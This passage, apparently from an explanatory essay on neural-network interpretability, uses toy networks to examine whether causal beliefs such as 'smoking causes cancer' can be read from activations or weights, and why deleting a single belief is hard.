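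Both dictionaries for "smoking causes cancer" match the activations exactly, so matching the activations still can't decide between them. If there is one correct explanation, we need another test to identify it, such as how well each dictionary describes new combinations or whether the network's later layers respond to the parts separately. We also need to limit how complicated the map between explanation and network can be, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a complicated enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task.

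### What no change of coordinates can recover

If two situations give a network the same activations, no method that uses only those activations can tell them apart, whether it is a rotation, a dictionary or a larger probe. The two units have the same activations when all three features are active as when none is. A code that only adds smoking, cancer and causation has the same problem, because "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" give the same sum. But in a transformer the missing information may be at another token or in an earlier layer, so a researcher has to look there before concluding that the network has lost it.

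Weights have a similar limit. Suppose the network with four weights gets a third input, (1, 0), which is halfway between smoking and rain. The output has to be (2, −1), halfway between cancer and floods. Changing that output also changes the output for smoking or for rain. Hidden units with a non-linear response would allow more separate associations, but a network of fixed size and precision can store only a limited number.

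The associations for smoking and rain were unreadable only in the original coordinates. In a large network, finding the right coordinates may take many labelled examples and a lot of computing, and a researcher may never find them. That failure wouldn't prove that the network has no separate states.

"Cats have legs" is different because Network A answered it correctly without being taught it. The network's weights already determined the answer before the question, but it had no activation pattern for the statement. A language model may likewise conclude that a brand of pipe tobacco causes cancer even though its training text never mentions that brand. Nobody could list all of a model's causal beliefs, because there is no end to such statements, but a researcher can ask about any one of them and examine the resulting activations.

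Deleting a single belief may be harder. Under the rule for Network A, "cats have legs" and "dogs have legs" both total 4, so no change to the cut-offs can make the network reject the first and accept the second. The researcher would have to add an exception, such as a hidden unit that responds only to "cats have legs" and switches the output off.
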